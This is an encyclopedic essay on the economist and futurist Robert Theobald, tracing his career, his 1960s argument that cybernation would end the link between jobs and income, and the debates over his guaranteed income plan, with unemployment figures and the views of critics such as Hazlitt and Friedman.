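# Robert Theobald (1929–1999), Economist and Futurist: His Career, Books and Ideas

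## Education, move to America and freelance career

Robert Theobald (1929–1999) was a British economist and futurist who studied and lectured on how society might develop. He spent most of his career in the United States, where he wrote or edited more than twenty books. In the 1960s he became known for arguing that computers would soon do so much of the work that wages could no longer be the main way to distribute income. He concluded that government should pay everyone an income as a right. From about 1970 he worked mostly on helping citizens discuss and shape the future of the places where they lived.

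Two terms need defining first. Cybernation is the 1960s word for combining computers with automatic machinery so that production needs few workers. Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, distinguished it from automation. He described an automated line as one that turns a block of metal into a finished engine block but is inflexible. When a computer controls the machines, the system can make decisions, so it can take over many more kinds of job. A guaranteed income is a government promise that nobody's income will fall below a set level, whether or not the person works.

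### From Madras to Harvard

Theobald was born in Madras (now Chennai), India, on 11 June 1929, the son of a British businessman working there. Sources disagree about when he moved to England. He was 7 according to both *The Pitfalls Of Success*, a 1997 profile in Spokane, Washington's daily paper, The Spokesman-Review, and *Robert Theobald, 70, Futurist And Author*, a November 1999 obituary in The Seattle Times. But *Theobald, Robert* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and *Robert Theobald* in Unlocking the Airwaves, an online archive of educational radio, place him in Britain only from 1945, the year he turned 16.

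The obituary adds little evidence because whole phrases in it match the earlier profile. But the profile's reporter had interviewed Theobald, so the age of 7 may well have come from him and is more likely to be right. Both dates could be right if he went to England as a child, spent the war in India and returned to England in 1945, but that is only a guess.

He studied economics at Cambridge and then worked in France, spending three years in Paris according to the radio archive's entry. In the late 1950s he began graduate study at Harvard. The newspapers report only that he "continued his studies" there, but Stephen Silha, a journalist and friend, wrote in *Robert Theobald*, a memoir published in The Christian Science Monitor in March 2000, that Theobald dropped out. Silha is probably right, since neither newspaper credits Theobald with a Harvard degree.

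Around this time, if The Spokesman-Review gives events in the correct order, Theobald had the idea behind much of his later work. Walking home one day, he decided that people had been manipulated into centring their lives on jobs and consumption because the economic system depended on it. He then asked what an economy would look like if people designed it to suit the culture they wanted.

Sources differ slightly on when Theobald moved to America. Open Library's *Robert Theobald* (2008) places the move in the late 1950s, and the science fiction encyclopedia places it around 1960. The earlier date fits better with his years at Harvard. Silha's memoir takes him straight from Harvard to Arizona, where he rode horses, but this skips several years. He was apparently living in New York in 1964, when his essay on cybernation complained about the salesmen with shoddy goods whom "we" in upper Manhattan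 all knew. By 1974 his address was in Wickenburg, a small town in Arizona. He later lived in New Orleans, and in 1997 he moved to Spokane, where friends looked after him during treatment for cancer of the esophagus. He died there on 27 November 1999.

### *The Rich and the Poor*

Theobald's first book on the large questions of economics was *The Rich and the Poor* (1960). Some lists of his works date it to 1959, but a catalogue shared by Central American universities records that the New York firm of Clarkson N. Potter published it in 1960, and the University of the Philippines gives 1960 as the copyright year. The hardback had 196 pages, with a six-page bibliography. A mass-market edition in the Mentor series followed, which suggests that the publishers saw a readership beyond economists.

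The subtitle was "a study of the economics of rising expectations". In the 1950s, writers on economic development used "rising expectations" to describe a change in poor countries, where people who had learned how the rich world lived no longer accepted their own poverty and expected their governments to reduce it within their lifetimes. Wants can rise as fast as news travels, but output grows only as fast as a country can save, build and train, and a growing population has to share the increase. A country can therefore get richer by ordinary measures while its people feel further than ever from the living standards they think they should have.

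Several other economists were writing about the same subject. Gunnar Myrdal of Sweden had published *Rich Lands and Poor* in 1957, and Barbara Ward of Britain published *The Rich Nations and the Poor Nations* in 1962. Theobald's book had less influence than either, and the journalists who later summed up his life did not mention it. His next book, *The Challenge of Abundance*, came out in 1961, and from then on he wrote mainly about the opposite problem, a rich country able to produce more than its people had the money to buy.

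### Public attention and the Kennedy claim

Theobald reached a national audience in the spring of 1963. According to *This Week in 'Nation' History*, The Nation gave its entire issue of 11 May to his nine-chapter essay, which came out as the book *Free Men and Free Markets* later that year. In March 1964 he signed *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson on cybernation, weaponry and human rights. The memorandum was a committee's joint statement and came ten months after the *Nation* issue, though the biography at Open Library calls it his book and credits it with making his name. Also in 1964, the Chicago broadcaster Studs Terkel interviewed him for half an hour, a programme that survives as WFMT's *Discussing "America and the rest of the world" and interviewing Robert Theobald*.

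Silha wrote in The Christian Science Monitor that Theobald also advised President Kennedy and used the opportunity to promote a guaranteed annual income. Neither the Spokane profile nor the Seattle obituary mentions this, and the dates fit badly. In 1997 the Spokane reporter wrote that the White House and *The New York Times* had first shown interest 33 years earlier, in 1964, but Kennedy had died in November 1963.

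Theobald and Kennedy could have been in contact in Kennedy's last six months, after the *Nation* essay. But Silha was writing a tribute from memory, and he also wrote, incorrectly, that Richard Nixon later put the guaranteed income into effect in modified form. Nixon's plan for families with children never got through the Senate, though Congress did pass a narrower guarantee for old, blind and disabled people in 1972. The most likely explanation is that Silha confused Kennedy with Johnson, who was sent the 1964 memorandum. Without a letter or a White House record to support it, the Kennedy story is best left out of accounts of Theobald's career.

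### Working without an employer

Theobald made his living from books, lectures, broadcasts and consulting. The Spokesman-Review reported that he never built up a staff or took a permanent position with a university, foundation or think tank.

Some of Theobald's writing was practical. VIAF's *Theobald, Robert*, a listing that combines the records of many national libraries, includes *Business Potential in the European Common Market* and *Profit Potential in the Developing Countries*. These appear to be a consultant's work for company planners. The listing has no dates, but the subjects suggest the late 1950s or the 1960s. It also includes Japanese editions of *Free Men and Free Markets* and *The Guaranteed Income*, so his economic ideas spread beyond America.

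Theobald lectured for four decades, and a recording from April 1974, *How is the World Changing?*, shows his approach. Speaking to a conference of volunteers at Augsburg College in Minneapolis, Theobald (1974) began by saying that some keynote speeches make an audience feel good and others set a challenge, and that his was the second sort. He then asked why a country with so many volunteers still had so much poverty, addiction and crime. He answered that volunteers saw their job as filling the cracks in a system they assumed to be working. For example, they helped the people whom prisons had treated worst but left the prisons alone.

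Theobald disagreed in advance with Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, who was due to speak the following night. As Theobald understood it, Nader wanted voluntary groups to press for laws that would force businesses to behave decently. Theobald saw no more reason to trust government agencies than companies unless both changed. He wanted people to see that acting against society's interests meant acting against their own. Persuading them of this would be much harder than passing a law, and he admitted that it might be impossible. Before finishing, he gave out his address and invited anyone interested to write, saying that Wickenburg had about 3,000 people, so a letter would reach him.

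In August 1976 Theobald gave a talk called *The Role of Rural America in the Year 2000* at a conference in Crookston, Minnesota. He opened bluntly, classing the previous speaker with people who expect the future to go on much like the past. Minnesota Public Radio, which keeps the recording in its archive, describes him as an expert in rural planning who consulted for the Northwest Regional Commission in Spokane. He also consulted with the United Nations, corporate executives and church groups, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Silha remembered that he sometimes called himself "a secular preacher" and preferred "radical economist" to "futurist".

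Theobald's independence took him to the edge of bankruptcy three times and left him in obscurity for decades, The Spokesman-Review reported. His friends attributed both to his principles. Robert Stilger, a Spokane colleague of thirty years, told the paper that fame comes easily to people who are good at blaming others or who have a list of things everyone must do, and that Theobald refused to do either. Silha said Theobald wanted to be a "public intellectual" and to stay clear of "industrial-era institutions". He would not employ a secretary because he thought people needed new ways of working together, and he made it a rule to answer every call and query within three days.

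Some of this is surely true, but both men were close to him, and friends tend to describe a career as a choice even when it may partly have resulted from bad luck or a shortage of offers. He also lacked things a permanent job would have given him, such as students or colleagues to carry on his arguments and a salary between books.

Unlocking the Airwaves, however, lists Columbia University as an employer, without a date or a job title, and the entry is still unconfirmed. Columbia is in upper Manhattan, where Theobald seems to have been living in 1964. A short spell of teaching there would be consistent with the Spokane paper, which ruled out only a permanent post, but would contradict Silha, who wrote that Theobald never affiliated with a university.

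### Books as drafts, and the main titles

Theobald first issued most of his books as "pre-publication copies", Silha recalled, with space for readers to dispute his ideas and write in their own. The best-documented example is *Teg's 1994*, a novel he wrote with Jean M. Scott. Its heroine, Teg, has won a fellowship named after George Orwell, and in a series of dialogues she discusses how the world got to 1994 without becoming as bad as it might have. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Theobald and Scott circulated the text in 1969 as unbound mimeographed sheets to draw responses. When the Swallow Press of Chicago printed it in 1972, sixty pages consisted of readers' comments and the authors' own remarks.

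The method suited Theobald, who told audiences that experts did not have the answers. It also let him get criticism of a draft before publication, which a university economist can usually get from colleagues but which he had to seek by post. The drawback is that people who ask for an early copy of a book tend to be sympathetic already, so they are not the readers most likely to find a flaw in an economic argument.

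Counts of his output vary, from "more than 20" books at Open Library to "more than 25" in the Spokane profile, and much depends on how one treats edited collections and reissues. The main titles are these:

- 1960: *The Rich and the Poor*
- 1961: *The Challenge of Abundance*
- 1963: *Free Men and Free Markets*
- 1966: *The Guaranteed Income*, a collection he edited
- 1968: *An Alternative Future for America*
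- 1972: *Habit and Habitat*, and the printed edition of *Teg's 1994*
- 1976: *Beyond Despair* and *An Alternative Future for America's Third Century*
- 1982: *Avoiding 1984*
- 1987: *The Rapids of Change*
- 1997: *Reworking Success*

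## The argument that automation would break the link between jobs and income

Theobald wrote about the economics of plenty in *The Challenge of Abundance* (1961) and made his full case for separating income from jobs in *Free Men and Free Markets* (1963).

### From abundance to income without jobs

Theobald began by arguing that economists still assumed there was too little to go round, and so insisted that people earn their income through productive work. He thought technology had made this assumption out of date.

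In Partisan Review's *New Radicalism* (1965), a critic who was probably the economist Stephen Rousseas replied that Theobald had misread the word "scarcity". Economists call a resource scarce when it is limited and has a cost, so people have to choose how to use it. Resources are scarce in this sense in rich countries as well as poor ones. Theobald had offered farm surpluses as evidence of abundance, but the critic blamed those on the Senate, where thinly populated states have as many votes as crowded ones. The critic was right about the word, but Theobald's argument doesn't depend on it, because it requires only a surplus of workers large enough that many could not earn a living.

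In a 1967 interview quoted by Arthur (2016), a researcher for the Australian parliament, Theobald said that computers could take over all "structured tasks", meaning those whose rules can be written down in advance. These included much office work. In his 1964 essay on cybernation, Theobald cited estimates that conventional work might need only 10%, or even 2%, of the labour force. He added that a large proportion of people born in the 1950s and 1960s had no prospect of ever holding an ordinary job.

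Labour-saving machines do not have to cause unemployment, since output can grow fast enough to employ everyone. *Automation and the State*, a Commentary essay by another economist in Theobald's camp, estimated how fast it had to grow. Productivity was rising by 3.6% a year, so a private workforce of 60 million needed 2.1 million new jobs annually just to keep unemployment steady. Young people starting work needed another 1.5 million. The total, 3.6 million jobs, was 6% of the workforce, so output had to grow by roughly 6% a year.

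That would be difficult but not impossible. Theobald went further and said that no rate of growth would be enough. *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals* (Peel, 1967), a survey for Congress, reported that he saw unfilled jobs alongside unemployment and concluded that many of the jobless were unemployable at any wage society would accept. In 1964 he argued that machines were becoming more skilled, so anyone competing with them needed at least a high school diploma. The Department of Labor expected as many as 30% of students to leave school without one.

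Theobald also argued that people without wages buy less, so goods go unsold and factories stand partly idle. He estimated in 1964 that the country could have produced $60 billion more than it did, and that its capacity was growing by at least another $30 billion a year. This part of the argument assumes that whoever receives the income from the machines will not spend enough of it to replace those lost purchases. Theobald believed this, and wrote in *The Nation* that people with money had few unsatisfied needs, while people with many needs had no money.

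Theobald thought that if governments tried to keep everyone employed by pushing up production and consumption, they would create "a whirling dervish economy dependent on compulsive consumption", and officials would interfere in more and more markets. He concluded that a country should separate the distribution of income from production by guaranteeing everyone an income. Government could then leave markets alone, which explains the title *Free Men and Free Markets*.

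The argument rests on three factual claims: that computers would be able to do most kinds of work, that growth could not create enough jobs for the people they displaced, and that lost wages would leave goods unsold. The conclusion is a recommendation, which does not follow from these claims alone. A country with too little work could also shorten the working week, for example.

In The Nation of 11 May 1963, Theobald wrote that unemployment rates "must…be expected to rise". He predicted that the increase would be concentrated among the unskilled, older workers and young people entering the labour force, and that minority groups would also be hard hit. He ruled out the usual remedy: "No conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result."

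### *The Triple Revolution*

A committee took the argument to the White House in March 1964. Its chief organiser, W. H. Ferry, started the project and based it largely on Theobald's ideas. Ferry was vice-president of the Fund for the Republic and of its Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, California. The Center had already published *Cybernation*, a pamphlet in which Michael (1962) called the spread of computers a "silent conquest".

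The result was *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum of about eight pages by the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964). Twenty-six people signed the covering letter to President Johnson, including Theobald, the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker.

Theobald may well have drafted part of the memorandum. His August 1964 essay has the same passages on hidden unemployment, school drop-outs and poverty, often word for word, and the same long quotation from the Secretary of Labor. But the essay came out five months after the memorandum, so he could instead have copied from the committee.

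The three revolutions were these:

- Cybernation was creating almost unlimited productive capacity that needed less and less human labour.
- Nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation but could no longer win wars.
- People everywhere were demanding full human rights, and the American civil rights movement was the local example.

Most of the memorandum is about cybernation and its effect on the other two revolutions. The committee argued that Black Americans were asking for jobs just as jobs were disappearing, and it called promises of employment "a cruel and dangerous hoax". It also argued that official figures understated the problem. They showed about 4 million unemployed, but the committee thought more than 8 million people without work wanted it. It added that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 "through its own efforts".

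The committee's main demand was an adequate income for every individual and family as a matter of right. It also proposed a programme for the years of transition:

- training another 100,000 teachers a year
- spending at least $2 billion a year on public works
- building 700,000 to 1 million low-cost homes a year
- changing taxes to redistribute income
- using government licences to regulate the speed of cybernation

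Theobald and Boggs dissented from the transition programme in a footnote. They expected machines to fill any new conventional jobs, so they thought the proposals suited the old economy of scarcity better than the coming one. Their position was more consistent than that of the committee, which had called the promise of jobs a hoax yet estimated that every $1 billion of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs.

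Lee White, an assistant to the President, replied for the White House on 6 April. He promised "thoughtful consideration" and pointed to the War on Poverty and a planned commission on technological change. The trade paper Advertising Age printed the full memorandum that month. A hostile writer in the conservative journal Modern Age conceded that people already seemed to treat the memorandum as a benchmark for proposals on poverty and unemployment.

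On the left, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted the analysis but argued that capitalism could not solve the problem. In Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who expected computers to become very capable, rejected the prediction of mass unemployment. Martin Luther King used the memorandum's three revolutions in a sermon in Washington on 31 March 1968, four days before his death.

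### Unemployment from 1963 to 1969

Unemployment fell in almost every year after Theobald made his forecast. These are the annual averages published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which at the time grouped black Americans with other non-white people:

| Year | All workers | Aged 16–19 | Non-white workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1963 | 5.7% | 17.2% | 10.8% |
| 1964 | 5.2% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
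| 1965 | 4.5% | 14.8% | 8.1% |
| 1966 | 3.8% | 12.8% | 7.3% |
| 1967 | 3.8% | 12.9% | 7.4% |
| 1968 | 3.6% | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 12.2% | 6.4% |

Unemployment also fell among the other groups Theobald named. The rate for labourers outside farming, a rough stand-in for unskilled workers, fell from about 12% to under 7%, and the rate for men aged 55 to 64 fell by more than half.

Theobald correctly predicted which groups would be worst off, but he was wrong about the direction unemployment would take. Non-white workers were still about twice as likely as white workers to be unemployed in 1969. The teenage unemployment rate was three times the overall rate in 1963 and three and a half times in 1969. But these groups were already at a disadvantage when he wrote, so this part of his forecast was easier to get right.

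Growth reduced unemployment, which Theobald had said it could not do. The economy grew by about 6% a year from 1964 to 1966, roughly the rate that the *Commentary* arithmetic required, and unemployment fell by nearly two percentage points. President Johnson's economic advisers had expected a large tax cut to raise demand and bring unemployment down to 4%, with the greatest benefit going to the groups that had the most unemployment (Killingsworth 1979). Congress passed the cut in February 1964, and the rate reached 4% at the end of 1965. Between 1963 and 1969, the non-white rate fell by more than four points and the white rate by about two.

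Unemployment had already fallen to 5.1% by the time of Theobald's 1964 essay. He attributed the drop mainly to people who had given up looking for work, since the official count leaves them out. If he had been right, the share of adults in the labour force should have shrunk. Instead, it rose from 58.7% in 1963 to 60.1% in 1969 as more women took jobs, and total employment grew by about ten million.

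His explanation fits some of the groups he worried about better. The share of non-white men who were in the labour force fell by about three points over those years, so much of the improvement in their unemployment rate came from men who were no longer looking for work. Some of them were in school or retired, but others had probably given up.

The Vietnam War complicates the test, because the draft took young men out of the job market and military orders created work. The committee had argued in 1964 that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending. But unemployment had already fallen to about 4.4% by July 1965, when the large troop build-up was only beginning. It was also around 4% in 2000, when defence spending was about 3% of national output, far less than in the 1960s.

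Henry Hazlitt, a free-market journalist, used older figures to argue against Theobald in *Income Without Work* (1966), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education. He wrote that unemployment had averaged slightly under 5% over the previous twenty years and had not been growing. Two-thirds of the jobless had usually been out of work for no more than ten weeks, and total employment had set a record nearly every year.

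The record employment figure proves little, because employment usually reaches new highs as the population grows. The average unemployment rate also hides a trend that made Theobald's forecast look reasonable in 1963. Unemployment was higher at the end of each successive boom (2.9% in 1953, 4.3% in 1957 and 5.5% in 1960). Hazlitt's figures on how long people stayed unemployed are stronger evidence, because they do not fit with millions being permanently shut out of work. He also asked why a shortage of work should leave half the population idle when everyone could work half as much.

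### Wrong or early?

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964 to study the fears that Theobald and others had raised. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that its task was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". It had fourteen members, including the economist Robert Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell. By the time it reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8%, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014).

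*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, found that technological change had become faster but had not broken sharply with the past, and it expected no such break in the next ten years. It held that new machines did a lot to determine which people lost their jobs, but that the total number out of work depended mainly on whether demand kept up with what the economy could produce. This was close to the opposite of Theobald's view, and the later 1960s supported the report's conclusion.

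In The New York Review of Books in August 1965, Bell had already called the case for cybernation speculation rather than fact. He cited a *Fortune* article reporting that no major American industry had a fully automated process, ten years after computers came into use. A reader complained in a letter to the magazine that Bell gave productivity statistics too much authority, since economists had not agreed on how to measure technological change. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to Theobald's side, which relied on the same statistics as evidence that a revolution had begun.

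Bell was harsher in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973). He wrote that there had been "no spectacular jumps in productivity" and dismissed the fully automated economy as "a social-science fiction of the early 1960s". Productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973, although continued cybernation should have sped it up.

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, replied in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that the memorandum's predictions were early rather than wrong. He pointed to trends that had begun in the 1970s and 1980s, including stagnant wages, a smaller share of income going to labour, slow job growth after recessions and rising inequality. He also thought new software threatened jobs that earlier machines could not do.

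Ford's evidence supports Theobald's broader worry that the gains from technology would not reach most people through their pay. It supports the forecast itself much less strongly, because none of those trends is mass unemployment, and trade, weaker unions and government policy may explain part of them. Calling any forecast early is also a problem, since nothing can refute it if its date keeps moving. Theobald did give something like a date when he wrote that many people born in the 1950s and 1960s would never hold an ordinary job. In 2000, when those people were in their thirties and forties, about 82% of Americans aged 25 to 54 were in work, which was then a record.

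US unemployment was about 4.4% at the end of 2025, lower than when Theobald wrote. Two studies from that year looked for early effects of AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution examined the whole workforce and found no clear disruption in the mix of jobs. The finding on young workers resembles Theobald's warning about people entering the labour force, but it concerns one age group in certain occupations. Both studies rely on data that end in 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then.

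## The guaranteed income plan and its critics

Theobald designed his guaranteed income, which he called Basic Economic Security (BES), for an economy that was running out of jobs. Most of his critics judged it as a plan for the economy of the 1960s, when employers were still hiring.

### Who would qualify, and for how much

Theobald set out the legal principle in *The Guaranteed Income* (1966), a collection whose ten contributors included the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. Every American citizen would qualify, as would anyone who had lived in the country for five years in a row.

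Theobald wanted to make the income a constitutional right, so that no agency or court could suspend it. His reason, which Henry Hazlitt quoted in a hostile 1966 article for the Foundation for Economic Education, was that a government free to withdraw the income could deprive people of liberty and, in effect, of life. The fear makes sense if jobs are disappearing, because people with no prospect of wages would depend entirely on whoever controlled the payment. But a constitutional right to live "with dignity" doesn't fix a sum of money, so a hostile Congress could have respected the right and still let inflation reduce the payment's value.

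Theobald based the amounts on the income tax exemption, the part of a family's income that is not taxed. As Peel explained in her report for Congress, he thought exemptions had originally protected the money a family needed for a reasonable standard of living, until wartime taxes and inflation eroded this protection. He proposed raising them to $1,000 for each adult and $600 for each child. If a family's income fell short of its exemptions, the government would pay the whole difference.

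He later changed the rates to $1,050 and $650 and suggested raising them by at least 5% a year to keep up with prices and productivity. Two adults and two children would then be entitled to $3,400. In 1964, the official poverty line for a family of four was $3,130 and the median family income was $6,569. Theobald regarded his rates as bare subsistence.

The government would pay the money weekly and recalculate the amount once a year. BES would gradually replace Social Security, unemployment compensation, public assistance, food stamps and housing subsidies. A single retired worker with an above-average pension might have lost money under the plan, since the average Social Security pension in 1967 was about $85 a month, or $1,020 a year.

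### The 10% premium

Families with income of their own, from work or assets, would also receive a premium equal to 10% of that income. Peel gave the example of a family of four with an income of $2,000. The government would pay $1,400 to bring the family up to $3,400, then add a premium of $200, for a total of $3,600.

If a family's private income is *y*, the payment is $3,400 − 0.9*y* and the family's total income is $3,400 + 0.1*y*. The payment falls to zero when private income reaches about $3,778. Until then, the family gains only ten cents from each extra dollar it earns, in effect a 90% tax. Critics pointed out that this rate was higher than the one multimillionaires paid.

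Theobald argued that the premium was fair and would make the scheme easier to accept. It was not really meant to get people to work, since a strong incentive to look for work is little use to people who cannot find any. He eventually decided that some rival proposals did the same thing less clumsily.

The best-known rival was the negative income tax, a payment through the tax system that makes up part of the gap between a household's income and a set level. Milton Friedman, a free-market economist at the University of Chicago, proposed paying half the gap. James Tobin of Yale, who had advised President Kennedy, suggested an allowance of $400 a head, which would fall by a third of whatever the family earned. For a family of four, the three plans would have produced these total incomes:

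| Earnings | Theobald | Friedman | Tobin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $3,400 | $1,500 | $1,600 |
| $1,000 | $3,500 | $2,000 | $2,267 |
| $2,000 | $3,600 | $2,500 | $2,933 |
| $3,000 | $3,700 | $3,000 | $3,600 |

Theobald's plan was much the most generous to a family with no earnings. With $3,000 of earnings, it was only $100 better than Tobin's.

Friedman cared about the incentive to work because he thought there was plenty of work for unskilled people at a low enough wage. He blamed the minimum wage for pricing many of them out of jobs. He wanted people to earn what little they could and the government to top it up, and he thought 50% was the highest feasible rate. He admitted his own scheme would still discourage some work.

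Theobald and Friedman both wanted to abolish most existing welfare programmes and keep officials out of people's lives. Friedman hoped for smaller government and freer markets, while Theobald said his aim was "to move forward into a new societal order" rather than to go back to unrestricted competition.

Theobald could not simply have used Friedman's 50% rate, because his own guarantee of $3,400 was much higher than Friedman's. If the payment had fallen by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a family would have kept receiving money until it earned $6,800, which was more than the median family income in 1964. Over half of all families would have received something, and the rest would have had to pay for it. Theobald's 90% rate confined the payments to families near the poverty line. Friedman and Tobin instead kept costs down with low guarantees, and Tobin acknowledged that $400 a person was not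 enough to live on.

### Committed Spending

BES would have done little for an engineer or manager used to $10,000 a year, so Theobald proposed adding a second payment, Committed Spending, in *Free Men and Free Markets*. It was meant to protect middle-income families from a sudden fall in their standard of living when cybernation eliminated their jobs. The name presumably refers to mortgages and other bills that a household can't cut at short notice.

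Open Library lists *Committed Spending: A Route to Economic Security* (Doubleday, 1968), a 254-page book on the subject. Its entry for a later reprint records that the second edition of 1972 had a plainer title, *Middle Class Support*.

Committed Spending made some political sense, since the middle class was large and would have paid for much of BES. But it fit badly with the rest of Theobald's argument. To protect the living standards of people who used to earn more, it had to give them more, which kept part of the link between jobs and income that he wanted to break.

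### Hazlitt's objections

Hazlitt asked readers of the 1966 article to imagine a married man with two children who earns $2,500 a year from unpleasant, irregular work. The government guarantees him $3,130 and sends him a cheque for the missing $630. He is pleased for a day, then realises he could stop working and collect the full $3,130.

The example assumes that the government would take back every dollar the man earned. Under Theobald's plan he would have kept 10%, so with the same guarantee he would have had $3,380 if he worked and $3,130 if he didn't, a difference of $250 for a year's work. A full-time worker on the minimum wage of the time, $1.25 an hour, also earned about $2,500 a year and would in effect have worked for 12.5 cents an hour. Social Security tax would have taken $105 of the $250, at least until BES replaced the programme, and bus fares could easily have used up the rest.

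The premium makes no difference in Hazlitt's second example, in which a man who has earned $3,500 finds that his neighbour received $3,130 for going fishing. The man's year of work has gained him only $370, and Theobald's formula would add nothing because his earnings are slightly too high for any payment. Hazlitt had left out the premium, but including it barely weakens his objection. In a passage about a different scheme, he conceded that letting people keep ten cents in the dollar would leave "a little incentive".

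The ecologist William Vogt, a contributor to Theobald's own book, shared these doubts. He wrote that those who expected people to work even if they did not have to "seem to have lived sheltered lives". He asked who would shine shoes, wash cars or carry luggage once everyone could live without working.

Hazlitt's second objection was the cost. Another contributor had estimated that a guarantee of $3,000 would cost $11 billion a year, and one of $4,000 would cost $23 billion. Hazlitt replied that these figures assumed people would keep earning as much as before. He was right that this made them too low, but he gave no figure of his own. As a rough estimate, if all 34 million Americans then below the poverty line had stopped earning and collected an average of $850 each, a quarter of the family guarantee, the bill would have been about $29 billion, or 4% to 5% of national output. Savings on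 existing programmes would have reduced the bill, though it would have grown if workers just above the line had also given up their jobs.

Hazlitt's argument about who would pay was well supported. The federal income tax was raising about $51 billion a year, so even the $11 billion scheme would have required about a fifth more. Tax rates above 50% brought in only about $250 million, and people with incomes under $15,000 earned three-quarters of all personal income, so most of the money would have had to come from ordinary taxpayers. Hazlitt complained that Theobald's advocates were either vague or silent on this.

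Hazlitt also expected the guaranteed income to be added to existing welfare programmes rather than replace them. Politicians had promised in the 1930s that social insurance would reduce the need for relief, but spending on public assistance rose from $657 million in 1936 to $4.7 billion in 1963. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because public assistance took about three-quarters of 1% of national output in both years. Still, one might have expected that share to fall once the country had come out of the Depression.

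Hazlitt objected to the constitutional right on the grounds that one person's right is always someone else's obligation. He argued that if a man who refuses to work has a right to an income, other people have a duty to earn more than they need and hand over the surplus.

Taken strictly, this argument also rules out free schooling and most public relief. Theobald disagreed about where the money would come from. He cited Thomas Jefferson's belief that a man was free only if he could support himself from his own land. There was no longer enough land for everyone, Theobald argued, so people needed a right to a share of what the machines produced. That is a good answer if machines do nearly all the work. But in the 1960s most output still depended on people's labour, so Hazlitt was right that workers would be supporting non-workers.

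### The hearing of June 1968

On 25 June 1968, Hazlitt and Theobald testified one after the other before a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, which was holding hearings on income maintenance. Hazlitt repeated his arguments about incentives, cost and who would pay.

Theobald replied that the existing welfare system was worse for incentives. This had been true for most families on welfare, who lost a dollar of relief for each dollar they earned. But Congress had already begun to change the rule. A law passed in 1967 allowed states to let mothers on welfare keep the first $30 of their monthly earnings and a third of the rest, starting in January 1968, and required states to do so from July 1969. A mother earning $2,000 evenly over a year would keep about $907, compared with $200 under BES.

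The comparison also left out the people Hazlitt worried about most. Only about a quarter of poor Americans received public assistance in 1965, and many of the others had jobs. A low-paid worker who got no government help kept nearly all of any extra wages. BES would have raised that worker's income but also cut the reward for an extra hour's work by about nine-tenths.

Theobald's other reply was that although jobs were scarce, society had plenty of useful work for people to do, even if no employer would pay for it. His favourite example was studying. In his 1964 essay, he argued that a student was working at least as usefully as a man in a factory, and he proposed a salary for everyone in school or university from about age 14, rising as they got older.

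If there is useful work that employers won't pay for, the government could pay for it. Supporters of this idea wanted government to be the "employer of last resort", offering a job to anyone willing to work who couldn't find one elsewhere. The national commission on automation recommended a version of this in 1966, starting with 500,000 public service jobs. Guaranteed work avoids Hazlitt's main objection, because people have to work for the money.

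Theobald opposed it at the hearing, and his earlier writing suggests why. He believed many jobs were already make-work, so he saw no point in creating more just to pay wages. He also feared any government that could cut off a person's income, and a government that was the only available employer could do that. With a guaranteed income, people could choose for themselves what was worth doing.

The weakness of Theobald's position is that giving people an income doesn't organise their work. Someone who wants to look after old people or clean up a river usually needs colleagues, equipment and somebody in charge. A subsistence payment also doesn't replace a proper wage for the many unemployed people who wanted one. Theobald's fear of official power was reasonable, but a country could offer both government jobs and a guaranteed income, so that nobody had to take one of those jobs to survive.

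He also brought a new proposal to the hearing. The government would make a direct payment to every individual, rather than topping up low incomes, and would tax all other income. The Nation later described Theobald's guarantee as an unconditional payment to all citizens, which fits this version better than the original BES.

The change would have dealt with much of the incentive problem, because nobody would have lost the payment by working, and workers would have kept far more of each extra dollar than the ten cents BES allowed them. The difficulty was the cost, for which Theobald gave no figures. At his earlier rates, payments to about 130 million adults and 70 million children would have come to roughly $180 billion a year, about as much as the federal budget. The taxes to fund them would have taken about a quarter of all personal income, on top of the taxes needed for everything else,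 although most families would have got much of that money back in payments.

### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

The United States came closest to a guaranteed income with the Family Assistance Plan, which President Richard Nixon announced in August 1969. A family of four with no other income would have received $1,600 a year. It could have kept the first $720 it earned and half of anything above that, so a family earning $2,000 would have ended up with $2,960.

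The House of Representatives passed the bill in April 1970, but the Senate Finance Committee rejected it that November. Conservatives objected to adding millions of people to the welfare rolls, and welfare rights campaigners thought $1,600 was far too little. The House passed a revised version in 1971, which the Senate dropped the following year.

Silha was mistaken in believing that Nixon's plan was a modified form of Theobald's. It guaranteed less than half as much money, gave nothing to single people and childless couples, and required most adults who could work to accept a job or training or lose their share of the money. Nixon told the country that the plan was not a guaranteed income.

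The arithmetic of Nixon's plan was much closer to that of Friedman's and Tobin's proposals. Hazlitt (1969) attacked Friedman's proposal in *Fallacies of the Negative Income Tax*, and an editor's note to the reprint traces Nixon's plan to that proposal. However, Friedman did not support the final bill, because families that earned more would also have lost food stamps and other benefits, leaving them little reason to work.

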